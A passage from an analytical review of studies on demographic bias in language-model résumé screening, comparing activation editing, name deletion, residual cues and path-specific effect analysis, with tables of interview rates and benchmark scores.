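The next table shows the race gap in points, computed from the interview rates that Karvonen and Marks publish and averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a higher interview rate for Black candidates. The last two columns combine text from General Motors' careers page with the request for only the top 10%.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta text | Meta text, edited | GM text, top 10% | GM text, top 10%, edited |
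|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

The edit nearly eliminated the average race gap in both settings. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than most erasure studies offer, because the directions came from short artificial scenarios and the test used long, real résumés. Karvonen and Marks contrast this result with earlier work by other researchers, whose edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but transferred poorly between prompt templates.

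Gender gaps were smaller to begin with. With Meta's text, they ranged from 0.3 to 6.8 points before the edit and from 0.5 to 2.4 points after it, ignoring their direction. Karvonen and Marks summarise the remaining bias as always below 2.5%, but this describes averages in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the edited Gemma-3 12B, one instruction left a gap of 5.4 points in favour of women and another a gap of 3.2 points in favour of men. Ignoring signs before averaging, the gender gap in that model was 2.6 points without the edit and 2.3 points with it, so the edit hardly helped. The race gap in the same model still fell from 10.3 to 1.6 points by this stricter measure. (Each prompt was tested on 222 résumés per group, so a single changed decision moves a gap by almost half a point, and some of the small gaps may be noise.)

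The edit also changed how many people got an interview. These are the average interview rates with Meta's text for the two models that had the largest race gaps:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, where both groups' rates ended up well above the favoured group's original rate. In Mistral, the gap closed because the rate for Black candidates fell by almost 13 points, while the rate for White candidates did not rise. This looks like the levelling down seen in some experiments on biographies. Without labels for who was qualified, there is no way to tell whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

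With the simple prompt, which had produced little bias, the edit changed average interview rates by at most 1.8 points. This is some evidence that the edit does not disturb decisions in general, but the acceptance rate with this prompt was around 90%, which left less room for change.

To check general ability, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
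|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss in MMLU score is negligible for two of the models, but for Gemma-3 12B it is large enough that an employer might prefer another model. MMLU does not test the ability to judge a résumé, so it cannot replace a measure of hiring accuracy.

### Cues that remain when the name is gone

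An employer could delete names instead of editing activations. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using 60 résumés in Japanese and five models. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender made no significant difference, but deleting the name removed almost all of the effect.

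The result was close to inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so they became identical once a filter replaced it with a neutral marker. The marker also caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the filtered résumés. Real résumés from women and men differ in many other ways that deleting names does not address.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the cues to ethnicity and gender that remain in a résumé without a name. They had a language model write one neutral résumé for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore. They then added languages, school or professional activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. For example, a résumé might list Malay as a language and volunteering at a mosque, or a robotics club and building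 computers. They made five variations of each neutral résumé for each of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, which gave 4,100 résumés including the originals.

All the models for which Tan and colleagues report recovery identified the groups easily, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they removed the details step by step. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. For gender, the F1 score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies too. They always removed languages last, so the experiment does not show how well mosque volunteering or a traditional dance would reveal ethnicity without them.

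Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on hiring decisions in two ways. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with added details and the neutral original. In the other, the model scored every résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. In both tests, the average difference between the best and worst groups was between six and seven points. Asking for a short explanation raised the difference slightly.

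Chinese men most often ranked highest. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women received the lowest scores. Men also scored higher than women within every ethnic group, the opposite of the gender preference that Karvonen and Marks found with American names. The direction of bias therefore depends on the country, the cues and the task, so an employer cannot correct it by always adding points for the same group.

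Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details and say that the gaps are not estimates of discrimination in real hiring. Some details may also be relevant to a job, as membership of a robotics club might be for an engineer, but the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate test with four models, the résumés differed from the neutral one only in the stated language. No advertisement required a particular language, yet the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often with all four models.

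One result from Karvonen and Marks suggests that an edit derived from names can also neutralise such cues. They replaced the names with membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, the gap was 2.1 points in the other direction in Gemma-3 12B and 1.0 in Mistral. The edit had never used college names, so the models apparently represent race in a similar way whether it comes from a name or a college.

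However, evidence from one cue and one pair of groups is limited. The edit would work on hobbies or languages only if the model represented the group they suggest along the same direction as it does for names. This is plausible for gender, at least when a hobby is strongly associated with men or women. A direction that separates Black from White Americans has no obvious connection to the difference between Malay and Chinese Singaporeans, so the edit would need new directions for those groups. It would also not remove a preference for the cue itself. If a model gives Mandarin speakers higher scores because the language is useful in business, removing ethnicity from its activations might not change those scores.

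Tan and colleagues did not test an edit. Their models include Gemma-3 12B, which Karvonen and Marks have already shown can be edited, so combining the two experiments would be straightforward. Until someone does, we have little reason to assume that an edit derived from names works for all the cues in a résumé.

Language models may add cues that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), models wrote German résumés from identical profiles under different names. Leininger and colleagues then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A classifier that counted words still identified the gender of the original name with 83% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

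The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often under women's names. Ethnicity was barely detectable. Leininger and colleagues measured only leakage, so we don't know from their results whether these clues affect who gets an interview. But deleting names at the screening stage can leave such clues in place if an applicant wrote the résumé with a language model that was given the name.

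### Legitimate and illegitimate paths to a score

Swapping names keeps a candidate's qualifications fixed. In a real pool of applicants, women and men may differ in education and experience, and an employer may be allowed to consider those differences. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) separates the influence of a résumé's qualifications, such as education and years of work, from that of its proxies, such as name and address. US employment law can permit a gap between groups that arises through job-related qualifications, while Yu and colleagues treat a gap that arises through proxies as impermissible.

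The total effect of gender on the score is the sum of three effects: one through qualifications, one through proxies and a direct effect that passes through neither. An invented example shows how to compute them. The women's résumés get an average score of 61. Changing only the direct influence of gender to male lowers this to 60, so the direct effect is −1. The next table starts from that 60 and replaces the women's qualifications, their proxies or both with the men's:

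| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 60 | 58 |
| Men's qualifications | 63 | 62 |

The effect of qualifications is 3 points with women's proxies and 4 with men's, so the effect under Yu and colleagues' method is the average, 3.5. The effect of proxies is −2 or −1, so the average is −1.5. The total is −1 + 3.5 − 1.5 = 1, which equals the difference between the men's 62 and the women's 61.

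An auditor who looked only at total scores would see a small advantage for men, of 1 point. An edit that removed the direct effect and the effect of proxies would increase that advantage to 3.5 points, all of it due to differences in qualifications. An erasure that works as intended can therefore widen the gap between groups. A more thorough erasure might also remove part of the career history, which would narrow the gap but discard information an employer has good reason to use.

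To estimate these effects, Yu and colleagues built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They drew combinations of gender, race, age, education and state from a large US population survey, and modelled years of experience with data from a second survey. In eight tests, language and vision-language models scored the résumés, some of which had a photo attached. The tests covered 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute.

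In 53 of the 120 cases, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. Qualifications alone explained the gap in 6 cases and proxies alone in another 6. In a further 6, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so there was no significant total gap. With this many tests, chance could account for some of the rarer patterns.

Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the person's gender or race. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. A model that sees only a résumé can respond to gender only through its text. Because the estimation groups rare values of some variables together, part of the "direct" effect could instead come from names or other details that these groups do not fully capture.

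Which paths count as legitimate is also a matter of judgement. An address may be a proxy for race in one job and relevant to the commute in another. Yu and colleagues say that other classifications are possible, and they have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size. They also did not apply erasure to any model. But their approach could show whether an edit such as ACE preserves the influence of qualifications, which a test with swapped names cannot do.

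### Biased representations, similar decisions

The benchmarks on biographies and tweets showed that leakage is a poor guide to bias in predictions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tests whether a person's group changes how competent a model represents them to be, which is more specific than leakage.

They wrote one set of sentences typical of an expert, such as a claim to have studied a topic for years, and another typical of a beginner. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave an expertise direction e. The expertise score of a text is the component of its activation h along this direction:

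expertise score = h·e / ‖e‖

In Fuentes and Mueller's main experiment, three open models answered work-related questions from users who mentioned their gender, race or income. The expertise scores differed between groups. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones. But the reading level of the answers, the experiment's measure of behaviour, hardly varied with race or gender, though it did vary with income.

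Fuentes and Mueller found that the expertise direction, e, affects the model's output. Adding a multiple of e to the activations made answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. The direction also affected hiring decisions on the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates without any change, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted.

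Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. In Gemma-2-2B they ranged from 46.8% for Black women to 50.5% for Black men, and in Llama-3-8B all four groups were between 94.6% and 95.5%. Fuentes and Mueller say in their main text that representations differed by group even though hiring rates did not. But in their appendix they report no significant group difference in expertise scores for the hiring task either, which contradicts that claim. The evidence for a contrast between representations and behaviour therefore comes from the work-related questions.

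The equal hiring rates give an employer little reassurance, because the prompts only named the job and asked for a decision, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with simple prompts. If a representation can influence decisions and differs between groups, that difference might matter once the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks looked for this kind of warning sign and found that models whose decisions on simple prompts involved more race- and gender-related features tended to become more biased in realistic settings. They had too few models to draw a conclusion, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

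### From simulation to live systems

Karvonen and Marks could test ACE only on open models, because the developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini do not give customers access to activations. An employer who uses a closed model has to rely on prompts, deleting names or whatever the developer has done to reduce bias. The developer could apply an edit internally, but outsiders could then check only the model's decisions. An employer who runs an open model can make the edit without retraining the model.

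Missing race and gender labels are less of an obstacle for ACE than for most methods, because ACE takes its directions from artificial texts. An employer can apply it and run tests with swapped names without knowing any applicant's race or gender. As with H-SAL, the employer does need that information to measure the gap among real applicants. The employer would also need a trustworthy record of who was qualified to find out whether qualified women and men have the same chance of an interview. The effect of an edit on accuracy also depends on that record, and on whether future applicants resemble the ones in it.

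None of these studies tested erasure in a live system. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only part of the hiring process. They also considered only two racial groups and two genders. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated models that had racial preferences. The participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time, so biased recommendations would often become biased decisions even when a recruiter could overrule them. The same paper cites research that found that vendors' claims about reducing bias in hiring tools are often unsubstantiated.

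The evidence on content moderation also comes from offline tests. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a BERT classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia. About 23% of the classifier's most predictive words referred to protected attributes, so it could label a friendly sentence toxic because it contained the word "gay". Greco and colleagues changed the training texts rather than the representation, and retraining the classifier on them reduced this reliance by 60% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. There is even less evidence for clinical text, because the medical experiments on erasure described earlier used images.

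A field trial in hiring could run an edited and an unedited model on the same applications, send candidates from both shortlists to interviewers who do not know which model chose each candidate, and compare the interview results. Unless the employer also interviewed a random sample of the candidates both models rejected, the trial could not measure how many qualified people from each group the models had missed.
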